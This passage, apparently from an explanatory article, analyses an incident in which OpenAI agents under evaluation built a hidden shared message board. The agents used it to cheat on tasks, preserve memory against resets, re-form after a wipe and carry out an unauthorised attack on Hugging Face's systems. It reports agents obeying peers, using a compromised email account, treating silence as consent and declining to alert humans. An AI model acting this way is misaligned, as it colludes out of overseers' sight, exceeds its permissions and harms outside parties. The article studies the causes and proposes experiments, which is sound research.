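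Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Its peers may then have supplied a justification for something it would have done anyway, which makes it harder to claim that the agents corrupted each other. He suggests that this selection may also explain why no agent was known, when he wrote, to have tried to report the others. The investigators searched all their records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None did, and one reason they gave was that reporting wasn't their task.

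Ordinary frustration also does not explain why agents helped peers with unrelated tasks. An agent trying to pass its own test might trade information, or take what others had found and give nothing back. Wijk and colleagues saw a few explicit trades but no real free-riding. The agents often joined whatever work was under way without asking how it would help them.

### What the board preserved

Budgets limited each agent to hours or days of work, but its notes remained on the board, so a project could continue after the agent stopped. The founder's handover is the clearest case. The experiments that PHASEONE[big] revived also depended on reports from agents that had already stopped.

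The board even helped agents that were still running. OpenAI's systems sometimes reset an agent's virtual computer and returned the agent to an earlier state, which erased its recent memory. Some agents began backing up their notes on the board. One found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

The board was wiped in early July, but agents were communicating again within a day of the restart, which suggests that the goal had not existed only on the board. Anderson uses this as an example of selection, since persistent groups survive a clean-up. But no group survived in the ordinary sense, because the earlier agents' messages were gone and the new agents had new tasks. Either the situation that had produced the first board or something in the model itself survived.

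Those two are hard to separate because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that built the new board ran on a model that had been in training while the old board existed. The model may have learned to look for such a channel. In that case the wipe cleared one store of experience but left what the model had learned, much as a captor's notes can remain after the captor is replaced. To test this, OpenAI would have had to restart the evaluation with a model trained entirely before May.

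The board mattered more once a group had formed, because new agents didn't have to rediscover what the others knew. Some joined within minutes of reading the messages. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had invented. But messages alone could not keep a project going. The ones about Hugging Face were still on the board on 12 July, after most of the attackers had stopped, and the attack faded anyway.

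### Training to take orders

OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which several agents work together on one task. During one training run that contributed to the main model, severe cases became more frequent as training went on. Anderson reports that OpenAI also blames such training for the agents' deference. This is a separate claim, because an agent could communicate with others without taking orders from them.

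Some agents behaved as if they were taking orders. When JAN183411 asked the others to hold back while it prepared its next step, one agent reasoned that it had to respect this and wait for permission. Another recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. A peer then told it to go ahead, setting a six-minute deadline.

However, the agents did not obey consistently. They invented rules for requesting a pause, vetoing a plan or claiming ownership of shared equipment, and often broke them. One agent that was complying with a hold noted that many others were not. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, took their silence as consent, and went ahead. Training to follow an orchestrator might explain why agents accepted work from strangers, but it would not by itself explain why they would ignore an acknowledged coordinator.

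The agents sometimes held back when one of them objected. An agent that had gained access to somebody's email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c, whose breakthrough had opened the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it. A single objection was enough because the first agent had invited a veto. Another agent judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and decided to stay out of it, but that did not stop the others.

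The same habit would have made the group easy to capture. Until 13 July, any agent could post under any name. That morning one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unintended action. Some agents then began signing important messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature. A component with its own goal could have exploited this by posing as PHASEONE[big] or JAN183411, much as the Cape honeybee imitates a queen.

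Similar behaviour in another developer's model would help show whether this kind of training is responsible. Anderson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across separate tests using public code repositories. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents similarly, but this is unconfirmed. If Anthropic trains them differently, the tendency to collaborate may come from something more general in how developers train capable agents.

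A direct experiment would compare two versions of one model, only one of which had learned to work under an orchestrator. Both would get impossible tasks and find a note with instructions from an unknown agent. Wijk and colleagues could not run such an experiment because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, and said that its own researchers could no longer use it.
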